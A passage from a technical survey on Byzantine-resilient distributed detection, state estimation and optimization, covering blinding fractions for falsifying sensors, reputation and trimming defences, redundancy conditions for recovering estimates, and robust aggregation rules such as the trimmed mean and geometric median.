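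Two-node arguments also gave a limit of one half for any trusted server, but here the limit holds for a much weaker attacker. Each Byzantine sensor acts independently and knows only its own noisy reading. If the attackers instead know the truth, or come close to it by pooling their readings, and always report the opposite, the "yes" rates become (1 − α)P_d with the event and (1 − α)P_f + α without it. For sensors with P_d = 0.8 and P_f = 0.2, both rates equal 0.5 at α = 37.5%, so collusion lowers the limit well below one half. The analysis also assumes that the centre is honest, messages arrive intact and honest sensors err independently of one another.

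### Larger messages, copies and trees

Sensors need not send single bits. Nadendla, Han and Varshney (2013), in *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, let each sensor sort its reading into one of Q levels and send the level's number. A Byzantine sensor never sends the true number and picks among the other Q − 1 with equal probability. If an honest sensor would send value m with probability p, the centre receives m from a randomly chosen sensor with probability

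α/(Q − 1) + p[1 − α − α/(Q − 1)]

The reading affects this only through p, and the bracket is zero when α = (Q − 1)/Q, the blinding fraction. This fraction is 50% with one bit per report, 75% with two, 87.5% with three and 99.6% with eight, but longer reports use more energy and bandwidth. Yang and colleagues list this as a result about choosing among Q hypotheses, but Q is the number of possible messages, and there can still be only two hypotheses.

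The gain depends on the attacker not knowing the truth or the thresholds between levels, and so being unable to tell which numbers stand for strong readings. Nadendla and colleagues give an example with readings centred on −1 without a signal and +1 with one, sorted into levels placed symmetrically around zero. An attacker who knew this could swap the highest level for the lowest, the second highest for the second lowest, and so on. If half the sensors did this, they would blind the centre for every Q, because the distributions under the two hypotheses are mirror images, and mixing either one equally with its mirror image gives the same result.

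Sending each report twice can also raise the limit. Hashlamoun, Brahma and Varshney (2018), in *Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks on Distributed Detection Systems Using Audit Bits*, do this with audit bits, copies of a sensor's bit that reach the centre through another sensor. According to Yang and colleagues, the blinding fraction in a Bayesian version can reach 1 under certain conditions.

If Byzantine sensors flip every bit they handle, the centre can identify them, even if almost all the sensors are Byzantine, by putting the sensors in pairs. Each sensor sends its own report and passes on a copy of its partner's, and the centre compares each report with its copy. In an honest pair, both copies match. In a mixed pair, the copy of the honest sensor's report is flipped, while the Byzantine sensor's report and its copy carry the same false bit. In a Byzantine pair, each sensor flips its partner's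 false bit back, so neither copy matches.

A cleverer attacker flips its own bit in both copies and relays its partner's bit faithfully. Every comparison then matches, so the copies add no information and the blinding fraction is one half again. The blinding fraction can therefore reach 1 only if the attackers' behaviour is restricted.

In a tree, sensors far from the centre send their bits to a parent, which forwards them along with its own. A Byzantine parent can flip every bit that passes through it. *Distributed Detection in Tree Topologies with Byzantines* (Kailkhura, Brahma and colleagues, 2013) studies trees in which the centre cannot tell which node sent which bit, because forwarding identities uses energy and a Byzantine relay could alter them anyway. It proves that Byzantine nodes can blind the centre exactly when they and their descendants make up at least half of all nodes. For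 example, suppose a tree has two nodes next to the centre, four below them and eight at the bottom, 14 in all. A node in the top row has six descendants, so an attacker can blind the centre by controlling that one node, or 7% of the sensors. An attacker who controls only bottom-row nodes needs seven of them.

In *Distributed Detection in Tree Networks*, Kailkhura, Brahma and colleagues (2014) consider a centre that knows which node sent each bit, for example because each node has its own time slot. Seven Byzantine nodes in the bottom row then no longer blind the centre, because the six nodes in the rows above still send usable reports. The smallest number of Byzantine nodes that can blind it is half the number in the top row, which in this tree is still one. Both results assume at most one Byzantine node on any path to the centre, because a second might flip the first one's false bits back.

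If the nodes near the centre matter most, a designer with a limited budget should protect them first. The 2014 paper models this as a game in which the designer spends first and the attacker responds. In one example with 6 top-row and 12 second-row nodes, the designer can spend 4, 3 or 2 units on each node, and capturing a node costs the attacker as much as the designer spent on it. With 60 units, the designer's best choice is to spend 4 on each top-row node and 3 on each second-row node. An attacker with 11 units then captures two top-row nodes and one second-row node. The solution is quick to compute only if the most expensive protection level costs at most k times as much as the cheapest, where k is the number of children each node has.

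### Adjusting the rule and judging the sensors

The simplest defence is to choose K with the attack in mind. Below the blinding fraction, the best K is the smallest whole number that is at least

[ln(p₀/p₁) + n ln((1 − π₀)/(1 − π₁))] / ln[π₁(1 − π₀)/(π₀(1 − π₁))]

where p₀ and p₁ are the prior probabilities of H₀ and H₁. For sensors whose two error rates are equal, and with equal priors, this is a majority vote whether or not anyone is flipping. For 100 sensors with P_d = 0.8 and P_f = 0.1, the best K is 42 when all are honest and 48 when 30% always flip.

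Such a centre has to know the attack. In their 2013 Bayesian paper, Kailkhura and colleagues also work out the best attack in other cases. If the attacker does not know K and wants to make each report as unreliable as possible, always flipping is best when the hypotheses are equally likely. If the event has a 90% prior probability, turning only "yes" into "no" is better, since false "yes" reports would usually be right. Against a centre that always uses the majority rule, the best attack may also flip in one direction only. A centre that knows only an upper limit on α can design for that limit, and the paper on large networks shows that its error then falls at least as fast as if the limit were the true share.

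A centre that collects reports over many rounds can learn about individual sensors. Nadendla and colleagues describe a scheme by Rawat and co-authors that counts how often each sensor disagrees with the centre's final decision over T rounds and excludes those above a threshold. If the final decisions are nearly always right, an honest 0.8/0.2 sensor disagrees in about 4 rounds out of 20, and one that always flips its report disagrees in about 16. Nadendla and colleagues extend the scheme to Q-valued messages by averaging the squared distance between what a sensor sent and what the centre expected. Lowering the threshold excludes more Byzantine sensors but also more honest ones.

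Attackers can respond by flipping fewer bits. A sensor that flips half of its bits disagrees in about 10 rounds out of 20, so it is harder to classify, but it also does less harm. When 30% of sensors are Byzantine, the gap between the two "yes" rates is 0.24 if those sensors always flip and 0.42 if they flip half the time, compared with 0.60 if all sensors are honest. The threat of exclusion therefore limits the damage even when the centre excludes nobody.

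Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, treats this contest as a game. The attackers choose how often to flip their reports, and the centre chooses its fusion rule expecting them to choose well. One version excludes sensors with low scores and applies a K-out-of-n rule to the rest, and another replaces the strict cut-off with a softer one. In a game with 20 sensors, where the centre judges four rounds of reports together, each side has a single best choice when six sensors are Byzantine. When eight are Byzantine, no such pair of choices exists and both sides have to randomise. An attacker can then exploit a centre tuned to one assumed flipping rate by picking another.

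These scores are partly circular because the centre judges sensors by a decision that they helped to make. If more than half the sensors always flip and the centre uses a majority vote, the honest sensors disagree with the decision most often and the centre expels them. If exactly half always flip, the records show two camps that contradict each other, and the centre cannot tell which is honest. One trusted sensor is enough to separate the camps over many rounds, because another honest 0.8/0.2 sensor agrees with it 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and one that always flips agrees 32% of the time. Blinding therefore limits what the centre can learn from anonymous reports in one round, and the centre can overcome it with a history of reports and some outside information.

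Excluding a sensor that the centre knows always flips its bits wastes information, because reversing those bits makes the sensor as good as an honest one. Vempaty and co-authors, whose work Nadendla and colleagues summarise, describe a scheme in which the centre learns each sensor's behaviour over time, compares it with what an honest sensor should do, and adapts the fusion rule accordingly. This works for steady attackers, but the correction can mislead the centre if a sensor changes its behaviour once the centre has begun to rely on it.

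### How much of this is screening

Chen, Kar and Moura (2018), in *The Internet of Things*, distinguish explicit defences from implicit ones. Explicit defences detect or identify the attack so that the system can correct for it, while implicit defences limit its effect without identifying the attackers. Screening methods such as the trimmed mean are implicit, but most defences in distributed detection are explicit.

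Trimming does not change the result of a majority vote on single-bit reports. If the centre drops f "yes" reports and f "no" reports, both sides lose the same number, so the same side wins. (If one side has fewer than f reports, it was losing anyway.) The median of a list of bits is likewise just the majority. The message format, rather than any trimming at the centre, limits each sensor's influence. A Byzantine sensor cannot send an extreme value such as −26, and it can change the count of "yes" reports by at most one. Majority votes on the signs of gradients later use the same idea in learning.

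Changing K corrects for expected bias without removing any reports. Reputation schemes do remove reports, but on the basis of a sensor's record, whereas trimming removes a value on the basis of the other values in the same round. A "yes" from an excluded sensor is identical to a "yes" from any other. Weighting by reputation partly excludes a sensor, while reversing a sensor's bits is the opposite of screening, since the centre makes full use of the false report. Detection therefore has the same one-half limit as the trusted-server problem, and its methods often exclude suspects too, but the procedures are similar only in the broadest sense.

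### Detection without a fusion centre

Screening in the stricter sense applies again when sensors exchange numbers with their neighbours. In consensus-based detection, the nodes run linear consensus on their measurements, such as the energy each received, and compare the number they agree on with a threshold. *Robust Consensus-Based Network Intrusion Detection in Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2016) applies the method to sensors that look for malicious network traffic, where an attacker has reason to corrupt some of them to hide an intrusion.

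Sending full measurements removes the protection that single bits gave. Kailkhura, Brahma and Varshney (2015), in *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks*, assume that Byzantine nodes know whether a signal is present. With probability P, each Byzantine node adds D to its measurement when there is no signal and subtracts D when there is one. If a signal raises an honest measurement by s on average, and a fraction α of the nodes are Byzantine, the signal raises the network's average by s − 2αPD. This is zero when α = s/(2PD). With P = 1 and D ten times s, one Byzantine node in twenty is enough. The network is then blind in a narrower sense than before, because its average has lost the signal but the individual measurements may not have. Their median would still be informative.

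Kailkhura and colleagues review several earlier defences that compare a node's value with those of its neighbours. One drops the value furthest from the local mean in every iteration. It can handle only one Byzantine node, and it discards a value even when no node is Byzantine. Others use thresholds that adapt to the local spread. One of these gradually reduces the weight of a deviating neighbour, so that a persistent attacker is eventually isolated but an honest node with an occasional odd reading is not.

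Their own method keeps the outliers. In the standard algorithm that they start from, a node sets the weight of its own measurement, and a Byzantine node can simply claim a large one. They let the neighbours set it instead:

xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + ε Σⱼ wⱼ[xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

The sum runs over node i's neighbours, and wⱼ is the weight they have agreed on for node j. If ε is small enough, all nodes converge to the weighted average of the starting measurements. Each node then estimates which neighbours are Byzantine and how they falsify data, and the weights are adjusted to match. The best weight for an identified attacker can be negative, which corresponds to reversing a bit. The method assumes that attackers falsify only their starting data and weights and then follow the update rule, on the grounds that other techniques would expose a node that broke it.

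Trimming, as in W-MSR, avoids these assumptions and guarantees a result within the range of the honest values, but that guarantee is poorly suited to detection. When the signal is weak, honest measurements fall on both sides of the threshold, so a result within their range can lead to either decision. Detection from many weak sensors also relies on averaging to reduce their noise, and W-MSR doesn't preserve the average.

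Taking more readings helps. In non-Bayesian learning, nodes keep observing while they communicate. Each node holds a score for one hypothesis over the other, updates it with new evidence and mixes it with its neighbours' scores. A Byzantine-resilient version trims the neighbours' scores before mixing. If every honest sensor can tell the hypotheses apart given enough readings, the scores based on their accumulated evidence all end up on the correct side of zero, so any value in the honest range gives the right answer. If some honest sensors cannot tell the hypotheses apart alone, the problem is harder and the network matters more. Trimming must then leave enough scores from neighbours that can.

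Kallas studies a cruder form of screening, which censors suspicious measurements before the averaging starts. In one simulation, 20 nodes have measurements centred on −2.5 when there is no event. An attacker adds 27 to each of two measurements, which raises the average by 2.7, to just above zero, and the network declares an event that did not happen. Censoring removes measurements with such large shifts, so the attacker tries smaller ones. Tightening the limit to catch these starts to remove honest measurements too. In the resulting game, both sides randomise their choices. With 20 nodes, the attacker's payoff at equilibrium is 0.018 when 10% of the measurements are corrupt and 0.110 when 20% are.

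All the trimming rules so far require the designer to choose f, the limit on the number of Byzantine nodes. *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (Huang, Liu and Shi, 2026) describes a method that does not. Each node builds up evidence from the gaps between its neighbours' states and its own, and the weight of a neighbour that is inconsistent enough falls to exactly zero. In the paper's experiments, the method identifies Byzantine nodes more accurately than classical resilient consensus. However, an attacker who stays close to the honest states gives it little evidence.

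## Estimation from corrupted sensors

A detector chooses between two hypotheses, whereas an estimator works out the value of a quantity, which often has several components that no single sensor can measure. For example, if eight thermometers along a pipe each measure the temperature at one point, their readings must be combined to estimate how fast the temperature rises along the pipe.

The standard model is linear. Sensor j reports

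yⱼ = hⱼ · w + noise

Here w is the unknown vector of d components, and hⱼ is a known row of d numbers that describes what sensor j measures. Stacking the rows gives a matrix H, so the model for all the sensors is y = Hw + noise. For the pipe, w holds the slope and intercept of a line, and hⱼ = (sⱼ, 1), where sⱼ is the position of sensor j.

### Two false readings out of eight

The usual estimator is least squares, which picks the w with the smallest sum of squared residuals. A residual is the gap between a reading and the fitted line's value at that position. Yang and colleagues use an example with a line and eight sensors to show that two false readings are enough to ruin the estimate.

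Suppose the sensors are at positions s = 1 to 8 and the true temperature at position s is 10 + s, with no noise. The last two sensors report 10 and 11 instead of 17 and 18.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Reading | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 10 | 11 |
| Residual from least squares | −1.75 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 3.25 | −2.75 | −1.75 |

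The fitted line is flat at 12.75, so the rise has disappeared.

Trimming the readings by value would not help, because 10 and 11 are ordinary temperatures for this pipe. A reading is suspicious only if it lies far from the fitted line, and the false readings have already shifted that line. The honest sensor at position 6 has the largest residual. If the server drops the two sensors with the largest residuals, it removes sensors 6 and 7. A new fit to the other six has a slope of 0.05, and sensors 6 and 7 still have the largest residuals, so repeating the step changes nothing.

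### How much redundancy recovery needs

The six honest readings still lie exactly on one line, so the server could look for the line that fits the most readings. This works whenever only one w fits all but at most f of the readings.

Suppose instead that two different vectors, w and w′, each explain the same readings with at most f of them false. Every sensor not presumed false under either vector agrees with both, so H(w − w′) is non-zero for at most 2f sensors. Conversely, if some non-zero z changes the predictions for at most 2f sensors, the attacker can split those sensors into two groups of at most f. When w is true and the first group reports as if w + z were true, the readings are the same as when w + z is true and the second group reports as if w were, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

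Without noise, the server can therefore always correct f false readings if and only if H keeps full column rank after the removal of any 2f rows, meaning that the remaining rows still determine w uniquely. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi prove a more general version in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) and point out that this is also the condition for a linear code over the real numbers to correct f errors.

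Any two distinct positions determine a line, so the server can lose any six of the eight rows and still recover it, which gives f = 3. With three false readings, the five honest ones lie on the true line, while any other line passes through at most four readings, one honest and three false. With four false readings, a wrong line could match as many sensors as the true one.

If every set of d rows determines w, the limit is f ≤ (n − d)/2. For d = 1 this is the n ≥ 2f + 1 condition for a trusted server, and each additional unknown requires one more sensor for the same f. The placement of the sensors matters as well as their number. If seven of the eight thermometers were at the same position, the slope would depend entirely on the eighth, and the system could not tolerate a single false reading.

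Chen and colleagues explain that the server can detect any attack on up to f sensors if H keeps full column rank after the removal of any f rows. To identify the false readings, the server needs H to keep full column rank after the removal of any 2f rows. Two different lines agree at no more than one position, so an attacker on the pipe must falsify at least seven readings to avoid detection.

### The cost of the search

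In principle, the best estimator picks the w that disagrees with the fewest sensors. With eight sensors and two false readings, the server could try all 28 pairs of sensors that might be false, but with 100 sensors and 20 false readings, it would have more than 10²⁰ sets to try.

*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) shows that no method can recover w in every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The readings are y = Hw + e, where e is non-zero only for false readings. Multiplying by a matrix F with FH = 0 removes w and leaves Fy = Fe. The server must then find the e with the fewest non-zero entries that satisfies these equations, which is the compressed sensing problem. Any compressed sensing problem can take this form, and compressed sensing is NP-hard.

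Fawzi and colleagues propose to minimise the sum of absolute residuals instead, a convex problem that computers solve quickly. This corrects every attack on f sensors exactly when, for any change to w, the f most affected sensors account for less than half of the total change in the predictions. On the pipe, moving from the true line to a flat line at 12 changes the eight predictions by 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The last two changes make up 11 of the total 22, exactly half, so the guarantee covers one false reading but not two. Both lines have a total absolute residual of 14, so the method does not distinguish between them. The exhaustive search tolerates three false readings on the same pipe.

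*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) solves the exact problem with a satisfiability modulo theories solver, which combines logical search with numerical constraints and can rule out many combinations of attacked sensors at once.

A third approach is closer to screening. Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression*, let the server start from an arbitrary estimate and improve it in rounds. In each round:

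1. The server sends out its estimate, and each node replies with the gradient of its squared error. For a node with one reading, this is the residual times hⱼ.
2. The server drops the f gradients with the largest norm (length).
3. It adds up the rest and moves the estimate in the opposite direction.

At the true w, every honest gradient is zero. There are at most f false gradients, so any that survives step 2 is no longer than some honest gradient, and its influence fades as the estimate approaches w. The honest gradients must still outweigh it, so the guarantee requires

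f/n < 1/(2 + μ/γ)

where μ bounds how fast one honest node's gradient can change and γ measures how strongly any n − 2f honest nodes together pull the estimate back. Since μ is at least γ, the bound never exceeds one third.

In their example, six nodes with one reading each estimate two unknowns. The bound on the fraction of Byzantine nodes is about 0.170, just enough to allow one in six, while exhaustive search would tolerate two. They simulate a Byzantine node that knows w and sends a gradient pointing the wrong way, with a norm just small enough to pass the filter, and the estimate still converges to w. For the eight thermometers, the bound is below 1%, so it does not cover even one false reading. The condition is only sufficient, however, and the method may do better in practice.

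Gupta and Vaidya also describe a variant that shortens the f longest gradients instead of dropping them. They state a better bound for it, which reaches one half when μ = γ, but leave the proof to a later revision.

### Quantities that change over time

Control systems need estimates of quantities that change over time, such as a vehicle's position and velocity. Fawzi and colleagues cite a real attack on one such system in 2000, when an intruder took over valve controllers in the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, Australia, and released a million litres of sewage.

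In secure state estimation, the unknown changes by a known rule, w(t + 1) = Aw(t), and the attacker controls the same f sensors throughout. A sensor's readings at successive times act as several rows of a larger matrix, so the attacker corrupts blocks of rows. By the earlier argument, the system must remain observable after the removal of any 2f sensors, meaning that the remaining sensors' readings over time determine w. This property is called 2f-sparse observability. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) notes that it cannot hold once half the sensors are attacked, since removing 2f of them would leave none.

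Suppose a vehicle moves at constant velocity and has three position sensors and two speedometers. Two readings from one position sensor are enough to determine both position and velocity, but speedometer readings alone cannot determine position. Removing any two sensors leaves at least one position sensor, so the system can tolerate f = 1 Byzantine sensor. If two position sensors were Byzantine, they could both add 50 metres to every reading, and the server could not tell whether those two or the third were corrupted.

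Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems tolerate the largest possible number of attacked sensors, ⌈n/2 − 1⌉, which would be two here. The vehicle is an exception because its matrices contain exact zeros, as the matrices of physical systems often do. Fawzi and colleagues also show that a controller with its own uncorrupted access to the state can often change the dynamics so that a remote monitor tolerates this maximum.

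Motion can also make the search easier. A linear system's state breaks down into modes, components that each grow, decay or oscillate at their own rate. Mao and colleagues show that the state can be recovered in polynomial time if each mode can be observed by at least 2f + 1 sensors individually. On the vehicle, each position sensor yields its own estimate of the state, and at least two of the three agree. When each rate belongs to only one independent mode, this condition is the same as 2f-sparse observability, so polynomial time is enough whenever the problem is solvable. On the pipe, nothing changes over time and no thermometer can determine the line alone. The NP-hardness proof relies on this kind of case. Mao and colleagues conjecture that the problem is intractable whenever fewer than 2f + 1 sensors can observe some mode.

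### The same condition in optimization

A matching condition applies to the optimization problem from the first section, where a server minimises the honest nodes' total cost. Gupta and Vaidya (2020) call it 2f-redundancy in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*. It requires the total cost of any n − 2f honest nodes to have the same minimisers as the total cost of all the honest nodes. For differentiable convex costs, they prove that a server can find an exact minimiser despite f Byzantine nodes if and only if 2f-redundancy holds.

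For a noiseless sensor, the natural cost is (yⱼ − hⱼ · w)². This is zero for every w that matches the reading, so the total cost of several sensors has a single minimiser exactly when their rows hⱼ determine w. Gupta and Vaidya therefore describe 2f-sparse observability as a special case of 2f-redundancy.

The proof that 2f-redundancy is necessary again uses two indistinguishable cases. Suppose a point v is optimal for some n − 2f honest nodes but not for the other f honest nodes. The Byzantine nodes can then claim that v is their unique best point, and the server cannot tell which of the two groups of f nodes is Byzantine. If the f nodes for which v is not optimal were Byzantine instead, v would be the only correct answer. The server must therefore output v, which is wrong in the actual case.

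In the proof of sufficiency, the server collects every cost function and looks for a set of n − f nodes and a point that minimises the total cost of every subset of n − 2f nodes in that set. At least one of these subsets contains only honest nodes, so by 2f-redundancy the point is correct. Like the exhaustive search for false readings, this procedure shows what is possible but is far too slow for large n.

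### Estimators without a server

Sensors in a peer-to-peer network must recover w by exchanging estimates with their neighbours. Of the three kinds of method for doing this, one screens messages, one limits readings and one raises an alarm.

Chen and colleagues describe a trimming method by LeBlanc and Hassan in which a few trusted nodes can measure their own values directly, giving the network fixed reference points that plain consensus lacks. Each remaining node knows only how its value differs from its neighbours' values. If a neighbour reports 20 degrees and is known to be 3 degrees warmer, the node infers that its own value is 17 degrees. It then applies W-MSR to these inferred values. With few enough Byzantine neighbours and a suitable network, all honest nodes recover their true values.

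A different defence is appropriate when the attacker falsifies readings but the nodes still follow the protocol. In another method that Chen and colleagues review, every sensor measures all of w and gives less weight to its own readings the further they are from its current estimate. This limits the influence of suspicious readings without discarding any. The network eventually recovers w if fewer than half of the sensors are under attack.

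When each sensor sees only part of w, nodes can combine their neighbours' estimates with their own data by a rule called consensus + innovations:

wᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ(t) − β Σⱼ [wᵢ(t) − wⱼ(t)] + α Hᵢᵀ[ȳᵢ(t) − Hᵢwᵢ(t)]

Here wᵢ(t) is node i's estimate of the whole vector, Hᵢ describes what the node measures, ȳᵢ(t) is the running average of its readings, and α and β are positive weights. The first correction moves the node's estimate toward its neighbours' estimates, and the second moves it toward agreement with the node's own data.

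Chen, Kar and Moura add an alarm to this rule. A node reports an attack if a neighbour's estimate differs from its own by more than a threshold that shrinks over time. To avoid the alarm, Byzantine nodes must send estimates ever closer to the honest ones, so in the limit they do no harm. Either some node raises the alarm or all honest nodes recover w, provided that the honest nodes form a connected network and can together determine w. The method does not need the redundancy of 2f because it may report an attack instead of correcting it. A looser threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets an attacker do more damage before it is caught.

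In one simulation, 500 sensors spread across nine city sectors each measure pollution in their own sector. When an attacker controls every sensor in the central sector, the other sensors neither recover the true levels there nor detect the attack, because they don't measure pollution in that sector. When the attacker controls half of the central sensors, the network either detects the attack or recovers the true levels, though more slowly than it would without an attack.

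*Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Observers for LTI Systems* (Mitra and Sundaram, 2018) again uses trimming, here to estimate a state that changes over time. An observer is an algorithm that tracks a system's state from its sensor readings. Nodes that can observe a given mode on their own estimate it directly, and every other node takes a trimmed mean of its neighbours' estimates of that mode.

The network must pass a test for each mode. The test starts with the set of nodes that observe the mode and repeatedly adds any node with at least 2f + 1 neighbours already in the set. The method works if, for every mode, the set eventually includes every node. This test takes polynomial time, whereas checking the r-robustness that W-MSR needs is coNP-complete. Here information flows outward from the nodes that observe the mode, whereas in W-MSR it flows back and forth between groups that might each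 keep their own value.

Trimming also reduces accuracy less here than in consensus. All honest estimates approach the same true value, so a result within their range approaches it too, however many honest messages the nodes discard. Mitra, in *New Approaches to Distributed State Estimation, Inference and Learning*, shows that the error can shrink exponentially at any rate the designer chooses. However, for each mode, some nodes must be able to observe it on their own, so the method does not work for the thermometers on the pipe.

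Other peer-to-peer methods rely on different conditions. The filter in *How to Secure Distributed Filters Under Sensor Attacks* (2020) needs a one-step version of sparse observability, in which the readings from a single moment must determine the state even after any 2f sensors are removed. Three position sensors would not meet this condition, because positions at one moment give no information about velocity. For optimization, *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) gives a peer-to-peer algorithm that finds an exact minimiser if the cost functions satisfy 2f-redundancy and some further conditions. *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy* (2024) adds a network condition that any deterministic method requires when the cost functions have only 2f-redundancy.

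In Chen and colleagues' terms, the exhaustive search is an explicit defence and the trimming observers are an implicit one. Once the search has found the attacked sensors, an operator can repair or permanently exclude them. Trimming may keep a false message in every round, but it needs no history or search, and it works even if the Byzantine nodes behave correctly for a while.

### Noise and nonlinear sensors

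Noise makes it impossible to identify the corrupted sensors perfectly, because a false reading that is off by less than the usual measurement error looks like an honest one. The rank condition that guarantees an exact answer without noise also does not limit the error when there is noise.

Suppose each honest thermometer on the pipe can be off by up to 0.5, and f = 3. Consider two possible temperature lines. The second is 1 lower than the first at position 1 and 1 higher at position 2, so it is 13 higher at position 8. Sensors 1 and 2 report values halfway between the lines, sensors 3 to 5 match the first line, and sensors 6 to 8 match the second. Either line is consistent with these readings, with three false readings and noise of at most 0.5. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 6.5 at position 8 in one of the two cases, which is 13 times the noise limit, even though the rank condition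 holds.

Liu and colleagues generalise 2f-redundancy to allow for this. Their (2f, ε)-redundancy requires the minimisers of the total cost of any n − 2f nodes to lie within ε of the minimisers for any n − f nodes that include those n − 2f. Without this condition, no deterministic method can guarantee an answer within ε of the honest minimiser. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021), the condition is also sufficient for an answer whose distance from the minimiser is of the order of ε. On the pipe, ε would be large because two neighbouring thermometers determine the slope poorly.

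If the costs are never negative but have no redundancy, Gupta and Vaidya's 2020 paper gives a weaker guarantee. The server finds the n − f nodes whose total cost has the lowest minimum and outputs the point that attains it. At that point, the total cost of some group of honest nodes that leaves out at most f of them is no higher than the minimum total cost of all the honest nodes. This limits the cost but not the distance from the true w, so it does not resolve the ambiguity between the two lines.

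*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) tries to detect only attacks that worsen the state estimate by more than a chosen tolerance, rather than to recover the state exactly.

Real sensors are also often nonlinear. A pollution sensor, for example, saturates at its maximum reading and gives the same value for all higher levels. The definition of 2f-redundancy does not assume linearity, and Gupta and Vaidya's exhaustive algorithm works even for non-convex costs. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves that 2f-sparse observability is necessary and sufficient for recovering the state of differentially flat systems, a class of nonlinear systems whose state can be computed from certain outputs and their changes over time. These results establish when recovery is possible, but the guarantees for the faster methods,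 including gradient filtering and the distributed observers, depend on convex costs or linear dynamics. Chen, Kar and Moura list fast-changing quantities and moving sensors among the open problems, since a mobile attacker can enter a new neighbourhood before its old neighbours have identified it.

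## Screening rules for vectors

In each round of training, a server receives a gradient from each of n nodes and must combine these n vectors into one. Each vector has d components, and d can be in the billions. If the reports were single numbers, the server could sort them and discard the largest and smallest, but vectors have no natural order. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the same length, and each is larger than the other in one component.

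Checking components one at a time can miss a false vector. If the honest vectors are (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (9, 9), each component of the false vector (1, 9) is within the honest range, but the vector is more than 5 away from every honest vector.

The server can screen vectors in four main ways. It can sort each component separately, discard whole vectors that lie far from the others, find the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, or limit the length of each vector's contribution. To compare these rules, suppose six honest nodes send (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1), and a Byzantine node sends (50, −50), so n = 7 and f = 1. The honest mean is (1.5, 1.42), but the mean of all seven vectors is (8.43, −5.93).

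### Discarding by coordinate

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, apply the median and the trimmed mean to each coordinate separately. In the example, the sorted first coordinates are 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2 and 50, and the sorted second coordinates are −50, 1, 1, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2. The coordinate-wise median is (1.5, 1). The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest value in each list and averages the rest, which gives (1.6, 1.3).

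Both rules need n ≥ 2f + 1, as they do for single numbers. Sorting every coordinate takes time of order dn log n, but the median can be found without a full sort in time of order dn, the same as plain averaging.

In each coordinate, the trimmed mean stays within the range of the honest values, but the resulting vector may lie outside the convex hull of the honest vectors. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0), which is outside the triangle they form.

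Yin and colleagues also ask how accurate the trained model can be. Suppose every node holds s examples from the same source and a share α of the nodes is Byzantine. For strongly convex problems, which have a single well-defined minimum, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

(1/√s)(α + 1/√n)

The first term is the unavoidable error caused by the Byzantine nodes, and the second reflects the usual gain from averaging over n nodes. The trimmed mean achieves this order, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on d. The median does too if s is at least about as large as n.

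These rates assume that extreme gradients are rare. The dimension matters much more if the only assumption is that the variance of the honest gradients is at most σ² in every direction. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of both coordinate-wise rules can then be of order σ√(αd), while the best possible error is of order σ√α. An error of σ√α in every coordinate gives a total error √d times as large, which is a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

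Coordinate-wise rules have an advantage when faults affect single numbers instead of whole nodes. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Phocas*, consider transmission errors that can corrupt any component of any vector. If seven nodes send vectors of seven components, one error per vector can make every vector false while leaving only one false value in each coordinate. A rule that outputs one of the received vectors must then output a false one, but a trimmed mean can tolerate these errors if fewer than half of the values in each coordinate are false.

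Their own rule, Phocas, keeps some of the honest values that trimming discards. The server computes the trimmed mean of each coordinate and then averages the n − f values nearest to it. In the example, this drops only 50 and −50 and returns the honest mean, (1.5, 1.42). The result is exact because the false values are extreme; with subtler ones, Phocas might discard an honest value and keep a false one.

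### Minimising total distance

The mean of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest sum of *squared* distances to them, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances. Because the distances are not squared, a distant vector has no more influence on the geometric median than a nearby one in the same direction. Unless the median coincides with a report, the unit vectors pointing from it toward the reports sum to zero. For the seven points, the geometric median is about (1.57, 1.26), and moving the false point from (50, −50) to (5000, −5000) would barely change it.

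A short argument shows why a majority of honest vectors is enough. Suppose all vectors except a share α lie within a distance r of some centre, and the geometric median lies at a distance R from that centre. Moving from the median to the centre would bring each vector inside the ball closer by at least R − 2r and take each of the others at most R further away. Since the median already has the smallest total distance, (1 − α)(R − 2r) cannot exceed αR, which gives

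R ≤ 2r(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)

If one vector in seven is false, the median is at most 2.4r from the centre. If 40% are false, the bound is 6r, and it grows without limit as the false fraction α approaches one half.

In their 2017 method for training, Chen and colleagues average the gradients in groups first:

1. The server divides the n nodes into k batches of equal size.
2. It averages the gradients within each batch.
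3. It takes the geometric median of the k averages.

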